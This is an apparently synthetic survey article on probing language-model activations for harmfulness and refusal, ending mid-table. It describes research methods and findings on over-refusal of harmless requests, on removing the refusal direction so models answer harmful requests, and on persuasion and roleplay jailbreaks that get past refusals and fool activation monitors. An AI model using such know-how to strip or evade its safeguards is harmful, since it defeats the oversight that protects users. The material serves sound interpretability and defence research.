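# Probing Language Models for Harmfulness Before and After Reasoning

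## What does a harmfulness probe measure, and how is it built?

A harmfulness probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and estimates whether the request to the model is harmful. Researchers build such probes partly for monitoring, because they need little data or computation. Tsatsos (2026) notes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that a few hundred labelled examples and one matrix multiplication per input are enough. Researchers also build probes to explain failures. When a model helps with a dangerous request, its activations may contain no sign of the danger, or a clear sign that did not lead to a refusal. Llorente-Saguer (2026) points out in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* that researchers cannot distinguish these two failures from the output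 alone.

Probing is older than the chatbots built on large language models. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks. They compared these probes to thermometers because each takes a reading at one place without changing the network.

Harmfulness probes have a new use in reasoning models, which write out working text before they answer. An ordinary chat model begins its answer right after the request, so whatever produces a refusal has to happen by then. In a reasoning model, hundreds of words may come between the request and the answer. Probes can help researchers study how much the request alone determines a refusal, before the reasoning begins.

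### Where the numbers come from

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. It turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the model Llama-3.1-8B), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer makes two additions to the vector x at position i. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write them, with some details left out, as

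x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ(next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small network, processes each token's vector separately. Each step's output is added to the token's vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. An activation is the value of the residual stream at one token and one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. It uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation.

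Attention reaches only backwards, so an activation can depend only on tokens up to its own position. The residual stream is a sum, so a probe on it picks up whatever any earlier layer has added. A probe that succeeds on the stream at layer 20 shows that the information is present by layer 20, but not that layer 20 computed it. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) therefore separates residual states from module updates, the vectors that a single attention or MLP step adds.

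Before the user's message reaches the model, chat software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show who is speaking. In the format that OpenAI (2025) documents for its gpt-oss models, one marker opens the user's message and another closes it, then a new opening marker and the word "assistant" start the model's turn. The model's output begins in a channel named "analysis", which holds the reasoning trace, and moves to a channel named "final" for the response. Other model families mark off the reasoning with a pair of tags, but the prompt still comes first, then the reasoning trace, then the response. Prompt processing is the model's pass over the prompt before it generates anything. Researchers often call it prefill.

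The request "How do I kill a Python process?" is a programming question that sounds alarming because of the verb "kill". Researchers take readings at five kinds of place for a request like this.

| Point of reading | In the example | Text the activation can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | the question mark | the whole request |
| Last template token | the last fixed token before the model writes | the request and the template |
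| First reasoning token | "The", if the trace opens "The user wants to stop a program" | the prompt and one word of reasoning |
| Later reasoning tokens | "program", say | the prompt and the reasoning so far |
| End of the trace | the marker that closes the reasoning | the prompt and the complete trace |

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the first two rows even though the whole request is available at both. In a post with the same title, the researchers explain that they do this because chat models refuse far fewer harmful instructions without the template tokens that follow the instruction. Something relevant to refusal seems to happen over those few tokens, although they have no content of their own.

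"Before the reasoning" also needs to be defined to the exact token. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* takes the reading for a token at the preceding position, where the model's output predicts that token. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) use the activation of the first reasoning token itself, which can already reflect which word that token is. They control for this with a second classifier that receives only the word.

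Reasoning traces differ in length, so researchers rescale them. Ri and colleagues space a hundred positions evenly over the trace. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) also uses a scale that ends at 100, but it starts at the first token of the prompt, so the midpoints of the two plots don't correspond.

### Two ways to fit a probe

The simplest probe needs no optimisation. Run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the activation at the same layer and position each time, and average each set. With μ₊ for the harmful mean and μ₋ for the harmless mean, the difference in means is

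r = μ₊ − μ₋, and at length one, r̂ = r / ‖r‖

The score of a new activation x is its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint m = (μ₊ + μ₋)/2:

s(x) = r̂ · (x − m)

A positive score means "harmful". The midpoint is only a convention, and a user who fears false alarms can set the threshold higher.

Logistic regression, the other standard probe, learns a weight vector w and an offset b from the labelled examples and returns a probability:

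p(x) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts w and b to make the examples' labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. Tsatsos first standardises the activations, which means shifting and rescaling every coordinate to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Otherwise, coordinates with a wide range could have too much influence on the fit. The score w · x + b is the signed distance from the probe's boundary, multiplied by the length of w. Moving x at right angles to w does not change the score, so a linear probe measures only variation along w.

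For a two-dimensional example, suppose two harmful requests give the activations (3, 1) and (2, 2), and two harmless ones give (0, 1) and (1, 2). The means are (2.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 1.5). Their difference is r = (2, 0), so r̂ = (1, 0), and the midpoint is (1.5, 1.5). A new request with activation (2.4, 0.5) scores (1, 0) · (0.9, −1.0) = 0.9, which puts it on the harmful side. A request at (2.4, 7) would also score 0.9, because the second coordinate doesn't affect the score. A logistic probe with w = (2, 0) and b = −3 has the same boundary and gives the new request a probability of σ(1.8), about 0.86, of being harmful.

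On these four points, logistic regression finds the same direction as the difference in means, but on other data the two directions can differ. If we swap the second coordinates of the two harmful points, they become (3, 2) and (2, 1). Both means stay the same, and so does r, but logistic regression without a penalty now turns towards (1, −1), 45 degrees from r. This is because the two points in each group differ by (1, 1), and the groups separate most cleanly at right angles to that difference, where every harmful point scores 1 and every harmless point scores −1.

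Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe this as a weakness of logistic regression. If the property the researcher wants to find lies along (1, 0), and an unrelated property accounts for the variation along (1, 1), the regression cancels the interference by tilting away from (1, 0). In their experiments on true and false statements, difference-in-means probes generalised about as well as other kinds and found directions with more causal influence on the model's output. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) makes the case for logistic regression, which learns from all the activations rather than from two averages and can separate groups that a difference-in-means probe separates badly. The tilt is therefore often an advantage for detection, but it is a reason for caution when a probe is used to support a claim about how the model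 represents harm or to intervene on the model.

Besides the formula, which is the smaller part of the design, a probe's designer has to choose which layer and tokens to read. Tsatsos averages over the last eight tokens of the prompt, tries every layer, and keeps the one that does best on held-out training prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer ranged from 12 to 23, depending on the split. Ri and colleagues read the final layer. Yin and colleagues train at the final token of each example and then apply the probe at every earlier position, which assumes that the same direction has the same meaning at every position.

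Llorente-Saguer compared two ways of building a harmfulness direction in four instruction-tuned models. One used the largest value of each coordinate across the prompt's tokens, and the other used the last template token at the same layer. The two directions were about 73 degrees apart, but each still separated harmful from harmless requests well when applied to the other's activations. Many directions can therefore classify harm, and training a successful probe finds one of them. "The" harmfulness direction means a direction for a particular model, layer, token position and set of examples.

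### Changing an activation along a direction

The same vector can serve as a tool for intervention. Steering adds a multiple of it to the activation while the model runs:

x′ = x + αr

Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along it:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ · x)

Arditi and colleagues used both operations to argue that a single direction controls refusal in chat models. They steered at one layer and all token positions, with α = 1. They ablated at every layer and token position because later layers could otherwise add the direction back.

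In the worked example, steering the harmless activation (1, 2) with α = 1 gives (3, 2), which is past the boundary at 1.5. Ablating the direction from the new request at (2.4, 0.5) gives (0, 0.5). The probe now classifies the request as harmless, but it would do the same for any ablated activation, because ablation sets the component along r̂ to zero. The average harmless request has a component of 0.5, so ablation moves the request past the harmless average rather than to a neutral point. In a real model, the position of zero relative to the two groups needs to be checked.

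### Three labels that share a name

A classifier learns whatever its labels encode, and work on "harmfulness" uses at least three different labels: whether the request is harmful, whether the model refuses it, and whether the response is harmful. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, built a moderation tool that assigns all three separately, which is useful because they can differ. If a model answers the Python question by declining to give "instructions for acts of violence", it has refused a harmless request with a harmless response. Checking only whether the response is harmful would miss this over-refusal. The labels also differ when a model goes along with a harmful request but its response is too vague to be useful.

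Human annotators find some of these labels harder to assign than others. Three annotators labeled each item in the *WildGuard* test set, and their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.72 for refusal, 0.55 for harmful requests and 0.50 for harmful responses. Refusal is the easiest to label, which may be partly why researchers use it as a stand-in for the other two.

Tsatsos uses the label that the writers of the test prompts gave each request. Yin and colleagues train on refusals and treat refusal as their measure of safety. Ri and colleagues label only the final response, which counts as a refusal if at least three of four automatic classifiers agree, so wavering in the reasoning trace does not affect the label unless it changes the response. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) trains its probes on the harmfulness of the whole exchange but scores every token as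 the response streams out, so the early scores are partly predictions about text the model has not yet generated.

A direction's name does not reliably show which labels were used to build it. The "refusal direction" of Arditi and colleagues is the mean activation over harmful requests minus the mean over harmless ones, so its labels mark whether a request is harmful, not whether the model refused it. They called it a refusal direction because, out of many candidates from different layers and template tokens, they picked the one that best switched refusal off and on. Zhao and colleagues use much the same subtraction at the last token of the request and call the result a harmfulness direction. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, instead group requests by whether the model consistently refused or consistently complied. If a chat model refuses nearly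 every harmful request and hardly any harmless one, the two groupings contain almost the same requests, and a probe trained on either label will appear to detect both harmfulness and refusal.

### Scoring the probe

Researchers mostly report two numbers. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the positive example scores higher) / (all positive–negative pairs)

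with ties counting half. Suppose three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three harmless ones 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the nine pairs, only 0.4 against 0.5 comes out the wrong way round, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. The measure uses only the ranking, and adding ten to every score would change nothing.

Balanced accuracy needs a threshold. It is the average of the accuracy on positive examples and the accuracy on negative ones. If a model refuses 10 of 100 requests, a probe that correctly identifies 8 of the 10 refusals and 63 of the 90 answered requests has a balanced accuracy of (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75. A classifier that always predicts "answered" is right on 90 of the 100 requests, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5. The threshold has to be set on data outside the test set, or the result overstates how well the probe performs. Ri and colleagues split their examples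 into five parts and set the threshold for each part using the other four.

Neither number is enough to tell whether a probe would work as an alarm. Llorente-Saguer also measured the share of harmful requests that a detector catches when it wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones. Two ways of fitting a direction had similar average AUROCs, 0.982 and 0.975, but caught 80% and 71% of harmful requests at that false-alarm rate. A publicly available safety classifier with 9 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.94 and caught 30%. A high score also doesn't show which difference between the harmful and harmless prompts the probe detected. In the data for that study, all the harmful prompts from one collection ended in a full stop and most of the harmless ones did not, so a classifier could have separated them almost perfectly by punctuation alone. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting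 anything.

### "Intuitive" and "deliberative" as measurements

*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* examines the reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B and contrasts an "intuitive harmfulness signal", present before the model deliberates, with explicit reasoning. The terms come from human psychology but can be defined without assuming anything about minds. An intuitive signal is information about harm or refusal that can be read from the activations before the model has written any reasoning. Strictly, this means reading it at the last template token, though the first reasoning token is a close substitute. A deliberative signal is information about harm or refusal that the reasoning trace produces or changes.

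To measure the intuitive signal, an experimenter trains a probe at the end of the prompt and tests it on new requests. To measure the deliberative signal, the experimenter holds the request fixed, varies the trace, and checks whether the later probe readings or the final response change with it. The trace can come from another run of the model, or the experimenter can supply one.

Yamaguchi and colleagues list three points at which a reasoning model's refusal could be determined: the transition from prompt to reasoning, the reasoning itself, or the transition from reasoning to response. If different reasoning traces for the same request lead to different outcomes, the request alone did not determine the outcome. They also note that a consistent outcome does not prove the request alone determined it, because a refusal might be determined during the reasoning and still be the same every time.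 Similarly, an accurate probe at the end of the prompt does not prove that the refusal was determined by then. For a blatantly harmful request, the activations at that point may predict the refusal perfectly simply because any competent reasoning would lead to it.

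## Are harmfulness and refusal the same signal inside a model?

Many researchers came to treat harmfulness and refusal as the same signal after Arditi and colleagues showed that a single direction inside a model could largely control whether it refused. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and used 64 more to choose among them. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests. With the direction removed, most of the refusals disappeared and the models gave unsafe answers. When the researchers added the direction on 100 harmless requests, the models refused those too. Permanently removing the direction from the largest model of each family changed scores on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic by at most 1.5 points, so the intervention had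 not simply broken the models.

One of the examples fits either reading of the direction, as harmfulness or as refusal. Asked for three health benefits of yoga while the researchers added the direction, the model Gemma 7B declined, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Adding the direction may have made the model represent yoga as harmful, or it may only have triggered a refusal. Models usually give a reason once they begin to refuse, and danger is probably the most common reason in their training data. Arditi and colleagues called "refusal direction" a functional description and allowed that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger". They also cited two earlier groups who had argued that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Even so, Zhao and colleagues point out that researchers have often used similarity to the refusal direction as a measure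 of harmfulness.

### The two missing kinds of request

A request can be harmful or harmless, and the model can refuse it or answer it, which gives four combinations.

| | The model refuses | The model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | a request for a burglary plan, declined | a request for a burglary plan, fulfilled |
| Harmless request | the question about killing a Python process, declined | the same question, answered |

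When a dataset contains only plainly harmful and plainly harmless requests, almost all of them fall in the top-left and bottom-right cells, where the harmfulness and refusal labels agree. Adding more requests of the same kind doesn't help tell the two signals apart.

A little algebra shows what the missing cells would add. Suppose that harm in the request adds a vector u to the activation, and that a coming refusal adds a vector v. Measured from the average answered harmless request, the refused harmful requests lie at u + v. The difference in means is therefore r = u + v, a mixture of the two. Harmful requests that the model answers lie at u, and harmless ones that it refuses lie at v. Scored along r from the midpoint, as in the previous section but without rescaling r to length one, they get

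s(harmful, answered) = ½(‖u‖² − ‖v‖²)

s(harmless, refused) = ½(‖v‖² − ‖u‖²)

With u = (2, 0) and v = (0, 1), the first score is 1.5 and the second is −1.5, so the probe sorts the unusual requests by harm. With u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 2), both signs flip, and the probe sorts them by refusal. Both probes classify the two ordinary cells perfectly, but their scores on the unusual requests show which signal is larger at a given layer and token. The smaller signal may still be present.

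### Sorting the model's mistakes

Zhao and colleagues collected requests for all four cells, using chat versions of Qwen2, Llama2 and Llama3. None of the requests used wording designed to get round the model's training. They averaged the activations for the refused harmful requests and, separately, for the answered harmless ones, then checked which average each mistake's activations were closer to.

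At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the other harmless ones. At the last template token, both kinds of mistake were instead closer to requests that had received the same response, whether an answer or a refusal. Zhao and colleagues also examined the other template tokens and the tokens just before them, but both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in all three models only at the last token of the request. In the algebra above, u is longer than v at the end of the request but shorter a few tokens later.

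The researchers raise an objection to their own reading of the second position. The activations there might still be grouped by harmfulness if the model has by then misjudged the request. A harmful request that the model answers would be grouped with the harmless ones because the model has come to represent it as harmless, and the grouping would look the same as under their reading.

When Zhao and colleagues added their harmfulness direction while the models processed harmless requests, the models began to refuse. Adding the refusal direction had the same effect. If recognising harm normally leads to refusal, both directions should produce refusals whether or not they represent the same thing, so this first steering experiment did not settle the question.

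### The reply inversion test

To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues used a task in which recognising harm and refusing lead to opposite replies. The prompt states what the user wants to do, asks whether this could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. This reverses the pattern of ordinary conversation, where "Certainly" opens a helpful answer and "No" belongs with refusals.

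Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with a request to make a cake and a request to make a bomb.

| What the user wants to make | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Steering with the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" (direction added) |
| A bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" (direction added) |

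Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer as a changed assessment of harm would. Adding the refusal direction leaves the cake answer at "No", but this alone is weak evidence that the direction doesn't represent harmfulness, since a direction with no effect in this format would give the same result. The bomb request gives stronger evidence, because a direction that represented harmfulness should have kept the answer at "Certainly", but the answer changed to "No". The refusal direction seems to make negative replies more likely, even when a negative reply means that the request is safe.

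A commenter on the researchers' post, jamies, objected that answering "No" to a question is not a refusal, and asked what the plotted "refusal rate" meant. A true refusal would be declining to answer. If the refusal direction produces "No" here, it has failed to produce a refusal, which casts doubt on whether it controls refusal. The researchers replied that the rate in this test is the share of "No" answers, because the prompt permits only two answers. They described the name "refusal direction" as mainly functional and suggested that the direction may work in a shallow way, by bringing out words the model learned to use when refusing. Without the fixed choice of answers, they expected the model to sometimes decline and sometimes still answer something like "No".

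The test gives fairly strong evidence that adding the refusal direction does not make the model treat a request as more harmful, but much less evidence that the direction represents a decision to decline. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) also gives evidence against reading it as a general signal for declining. The paper studies questions that are unanswerable because of how they are built. Across 11 models, the direction for recognising such a question was almost at right angles to the safety-refusal direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.087. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) The direction for responses that take account of the problem was about as far from the safety-refusal direction, at 0.08. The models rarely used standard refusal language for these questions, which fits the idea that the safety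 direction is tied to a particular style of reply.

### Latent Guard

If a model's activations still indicate that a request is harmful when the model fails to refuse it, a monitor can use them to detect the request. Zhao and colleagues built such a monitor, Latent Guard, which classifies a request as harmful or harmless by the cluster its activation falls in. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. On harmful prompts that had used persuasion to get past Qwen2, Latent Guard's accuracy was 75%, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

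All the prompts behind those two numbers are harmful, so the numbers are detection rates, and a classifier that flagged every request would score 100%. The researchers therefore also tested the guard on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, and report that it did particularly well on these. They also found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions hardly changed the harm signal, even though it changed the models' behaviour. This would be hard to explain if harmfulness and refusal were the same signal.

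### How far apart are the two directions?

The geometric evidence is less clear than the behavioural evidence. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama2. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B the similarity depends strongly on the layer, peaking around layer 12 and dropping from layer 20 to layer 28, where the two directions are nearly orthogonal. A researcher who looked only at the middle layers could reasonably conclude that harmfulness and refusal are the same signal.

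Measuring the two directions at different tokens should also lower their similarity, whatever the directions mean. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured how many dimensions the activations effectively use at different tokens in four models. The number was between 8 and 15 at the token where the chat template hands over to the model, and above 30 at tokens inside the text in the three models for which he gives a figure. With so few dimensions in use, the handover token may have little room for a direction computed from the request's content. The difference in position therefore partly explains a low cosine between a harmfulness direction from the end of the request and a refusal direction from the end of the template. It can't be the whole explanation, because Chua and colleagues compare the same two places and find the directions close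 together at mid-depth. Still, the reply inversion test is better evidence for a separation than any cosine.

### From recognising harm to refusing

In the steering experiments, adding the harmfulness direction produces refusals, which suggests that the two signals are connected even though they are separate. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* looks for this connection in the individual steps of the network. It uses 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair is a base model, trained only to predict text, and the assistant made from it by further training, or post-training.

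For recognition, the measure is how well a linear probe can separate harmful from harmless prompts using only the vector that one attention or MLP step adds to the residual stream. For refusal, the researchers take the residual stream at some intermediate point and convert it directly into scores z for the next word, as if the model stopped there. Refusal evidence is then

E = log Σ exp(z of refusal words) − log Σ exp(z of compliance words)

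A step's "refusal writing" is the amount by which it raises E. Its harm-selective writing is the average refusal writing on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones, which leaves the part that responds to harm. If a step raises E from 1 to 4 on harmful prompts and from 1 to 2 on harmless ones, its harm-selective writing is 3 − 1 = 2.

Averaged over layers, harmfulness probes worked better on attention steps than on MLP steps in all 36 models, and the gap was widest in the early layers. In all 18 assistants, MLP steps did more of the harm-selective refusal writing than attention steps. Post-training increased this writing in every pair of base model and assistant, but it didn't systematically make harmfulness easier to read, which was already possible in the base models. It also moved the writing towards the output. The median share of positive MLP writing done in the last quarter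 of the layers rose from 23% to 64%.

To test whether the two stages are linked, the researchers changed attention outputs early in the network, which shifted the refusal evidence at the end. Restoring the later MLP outputs to their original values removed much of the shift, while restoring later attention outputs had a much smaller effect. The refusal measure, E, is limited because it compares two lists of words, so it tracks the shallow kind of refusal that Zhao and colleagues describe in their reply to jamies. However, comparisons with control lists of other words rule out the possibility that MLP outputs only became stronger overall. In the assistants, the MLP steps wrote 4.2 times as strongly towards refusal words as towards the control words, up from 1.1 times in the base models.

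Reblitz-Richardson reaches a similar view of training by a different method. He used OLMo-3, an open model whose developers also released checkpoints from before and during post-training. He contrasted refused and answered requests in the base model, and the resulting direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with the finished assistant's refusal direction, about twice what unrelated directions with similar variance would give. The base model therefore has a weak precursor of the refusal direction, and post-training builds most of the final direction.

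To test what information refusal depends on, he also took 42 pairs of matched requests and copied part of the activation from one request in each pair to the other. He first copied a single harm direction, then included more of the model's representation of right and wrong. As he copied more, the effect on the model's moral judgements kept growing, while the effect on refusal levelled off after the harm direction. About three-quarters of what drives refusal lay outside the moral representation, so harm is one input among several. This causal result comes from OLMo-3 alone. In a smaller comparison, refusal in Llama-3.1-8B responded to broader moral content, and the result for Qwen2.5-7B was unclear.

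### When recognition does not lead to refusal

A two-stage process can fail at either stage, and *SafeDepth* (2026) counts failures at the second. A linear probe at the final token of the input separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 16. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 were on the dangerous side of the probe at layer 20 and still received a harmful answer. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the same final position group by behaviour. The two findings are compatible, because a larger refusal signal can hide a harm signal from a clustering test without removing it.

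Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, followed the harm signal through cases where a fictional setting led a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. They paired every harmful request with a benign one of the same topic and grammatical form, and took the difference between the two groups' mean activations. Call this difference r for the plain requests and δ for the same requests in the fictional setting. The fraction of the original contrast that survives is

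ρ = (δ · r) / ‖r‖²

A ρ near 1 means the contrast has kept its strength along the original direction, and a ρ near 0 means little of it remains. The contrast stayed strong over the tokens of the request. It shrank over the template tokens that introduce the answer, and was weaker there when the model stopped refusing than when it kept refusing. When the researchers added the lost part back at those template tokens, refusals returned, so the finding is more than a correlation. But ρ compares group averages, so it can't show whether the signal survived in any individual request.

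Chua and colleagues found that three types of successful attack on Llama-3.1-8B produced different combinations of harm and refusal signals. With one type, the harm signal stayed strong but the refusal signal disappeared. With another, both signals were weak. With the third, the harm signal was suppressed and the refusal signal was active, yet the model complied, so a high reading on the refusal direction did not guarantee a refusal. During the response, the harm signal was strong for two of the three types. By then the model was processing its own harmful text, so the later reading doesn't show that it had recognised the request as harmful all along.

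Zhao and colleagues found that, at the end of the request, models' internal representations of wrongly refused harmless requests group with those of other harmless requests. This suggests that the models correctly represent these requests as harmless and that the error arises at the refusal stage. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, however, wrongly refused requests had higher average harmfulness scores than harmless requests that the models answered, though lower scores than clearly harmful ones. Both findings can be true if a request about killing a Python process registers as slightly harmful. It would still be closer to the harmless average, but a sensitive refusal stage could react to it. Alarming words may also account for part of the higher score.

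*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* then used both readings to choose which reminder, if any, to add to a prompt before the model answered. It averaged three error rates over eight models: successful attacks, refusals of ordinary requests, and refusals of harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused before. The average was 38.1% when the choice relied on harmfulness alone, 35.0% with refusal writing alone, and 30.3% with both. We would expect two different signals to produce this kind of improvement, but two noisy measurements of a single signal could also do better together than alone.

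### Tying the two together

HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, is a fine-tuning method that tries to make harm and refusal signals occur together. Chua and colleagues measure the cosine p₁ between the activation at the last request token and the harmfulness direction, and the cosine p₂ between the activation at the last template token and the refusal direction. For a harmful request, training reduces the loss

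L = max(0, m − p₁) + max(0, m − p₂)

which reaches zero once both cosines are at least m. For a harmless request the loss is max(0, p₁) + max(0, p₂), which is zero when neither signal is present. A similar pair of losses applies to the first 32 tokens of the response. Training also teaches the model to give refusals to harmful requests and penalises changes in its answers to harmless ones.

The table compares the results with those of ordinary fine-tuning on the same requests. The attack figures are averages over four types of attack. The over-refusal figures come from XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

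| Model and measure | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, successful attacks | 43.0% | 15.7% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusal | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, successful attacks | 63.2% | 25.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, over-refusal | 9.1% | 33.9% | 2.6% |

On a second test, Llama's over-refusal rate rose from 7.4% to 8.1%. HARC also needs an existing signal to strengthen. For the type of attack that leaves both signals weak, the success rate on Llama fell only from 35% to 29%. A person with access to the model's weights can also easily undo the training.

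These results support HARC as a defence better than they support the explanation behind it, that refusal fails because its link with harm recognition is weak. The method does not isolate that link. Each term in the loss depends on one cosine, so the model can satisfy the two terms separately, without either signal causing the other. HARC also penalises changes in harmless answers, which ordinary fine-tuning does not, so the coupling is not the only difference between them. That penalty could account for some of the drop in over-refusal.

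### One harm signal or many?

Fraud, racial hatred and weapons have little in common beyond being harmful. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions can differ from one category of risk to another, while refusal directions are more consistent across categories. This is another difference between the two signals, and it would make sense if models refuse many kinds of harmful requests with the same few phrases.

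Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm in Llama-3.1-8B, from employment scams to data theft. The probes' 55 directions were almost the same. At every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of their combined squared length. If all 55 vectors were equally long and equally similar, this would require a cosine of about 0.95 between any two.

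The design probably made the 55 directions more alike. Each probe learned from only 10 harmful prompts, and all the probes used safe prompts from the same general collection of instructions. Any difference between that collection and the harmful one, including style, therefore goes into every direction. The probes' accuracy fell from 90% on held-out prompts of the same kind to 65% on prompts from other sources, which also suggests that they had learned something about the collections. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probe was still highly accurate, so the shared direction did not contain all the information that separates harmful prompts from safe ones.

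Training checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B suggest that the model represents harm with related but distinct directions. The directions for seven categories of harm are related from early in training but never merge. Those for violence and financial crime stay close to a general harm direction, while the one for privacy violations stays much further away. Steering the finished assistant towards harm makes it refuse far more often, but steering it away lowers its refusal rate only modestly.

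## Does the probe read harmfulness or the wording that goes with it?

The harm probes that Shah and colleagues trained lost accuracy on prompts from new sources. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found much larger drops and concluded that probes for harmful requests mostly learn surface patterns in the text and very little about its meaning.

They tested seven chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded each model's last-layer activation at the last token of the prompt. They used these activations to train a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Every training set combined one collection of harmful prompts with one collection of ordinary requests. Accuracy was above 98% on held-back prompts from the same two collections.

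In the next experiment, the probes were trained on ordinary instructions from Alpaca and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then tested on three collections that were new to them. Accuracy was between 79% and 95% on the ordinary requests in Dolly, but between 0% and 30.5% on the harmful prompts in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% on those in AdvBench. The worst case was Gemma-3-27b-it with ForbiddenQuestions, where accuracy fell from 99.4% on familiar data to 0.0% on HarmBench. The probes classified most unfamiliar prompts as harmless, whatever the prompts asked for.

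### From word counts to rewritten requests

Wang and colleagues first checked how accurate a classifier could be without a language model. They used naive Bayes, which counts how often each word, or each run of two or three words, occurs in harmful and in harmless training prompts, then combines these frequencies as if the words were independent. Its accuracy on familiar data ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. A high score on familiar data is therefore no evidence that a probe detects more than wording. This doesn't prove that the probes rely on word counts, because two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways. Probes on the output of the first layer support this conclusion, since they were 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data even though the model has barely begun to process the prompt there.

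In the second study, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests then classified the rewrites, for which the correct label was "harmless". For Gemma-3-4b-it on AdvBench, accuracy fell from 99.0% to 24.4%, so the probe wrongly flagged 75.6% of the rewrites as harmful.

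In the third study, GPT-4o changed the sentence structure of the harmless rewrites but kept their meaning, and the probes' accuracy recovered. The table gives results for probes whose ordinary requests came from Alpaca.

| Source of requests | Model | Original test data | Harmless rewrites | Rewrites, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Gemma-3-4b-it | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| AdvBench | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
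| AdvBench | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| HarmBench | Gemma-3-4b-it | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| HarmBench | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| HarmBench | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The false alarms on the rewrites are good evidence that the probes' scores depend heavily on sentence form. The recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers rephrased only harmless requests. A probe that classified every unfamiliar sentence as harmless would recover too, and the tests on unseen collections suggest that these probes tend to do this. Rephrasing the harmful originals as well would provide the missing control. If the probes still flagged them, their scores would have to depend on something besides form.

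Individual words also affect the probes. On the safe prompts in XSTest, such as the question about killing a Python process, the probes raised false alarms 40% to 80% of the time.

### A moved threshold or lost information?

Every prompt in HarmBench is harmful, so accuracy there is the share of prompts that score above the threshold. That share can drop to zero because the probe no longer separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, or because the scores of all unfamiliar prompts have moved down together and kept their order. The two invented cases below use a threshold of 0.

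| | Harmful scores | Harmless scores | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts passed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
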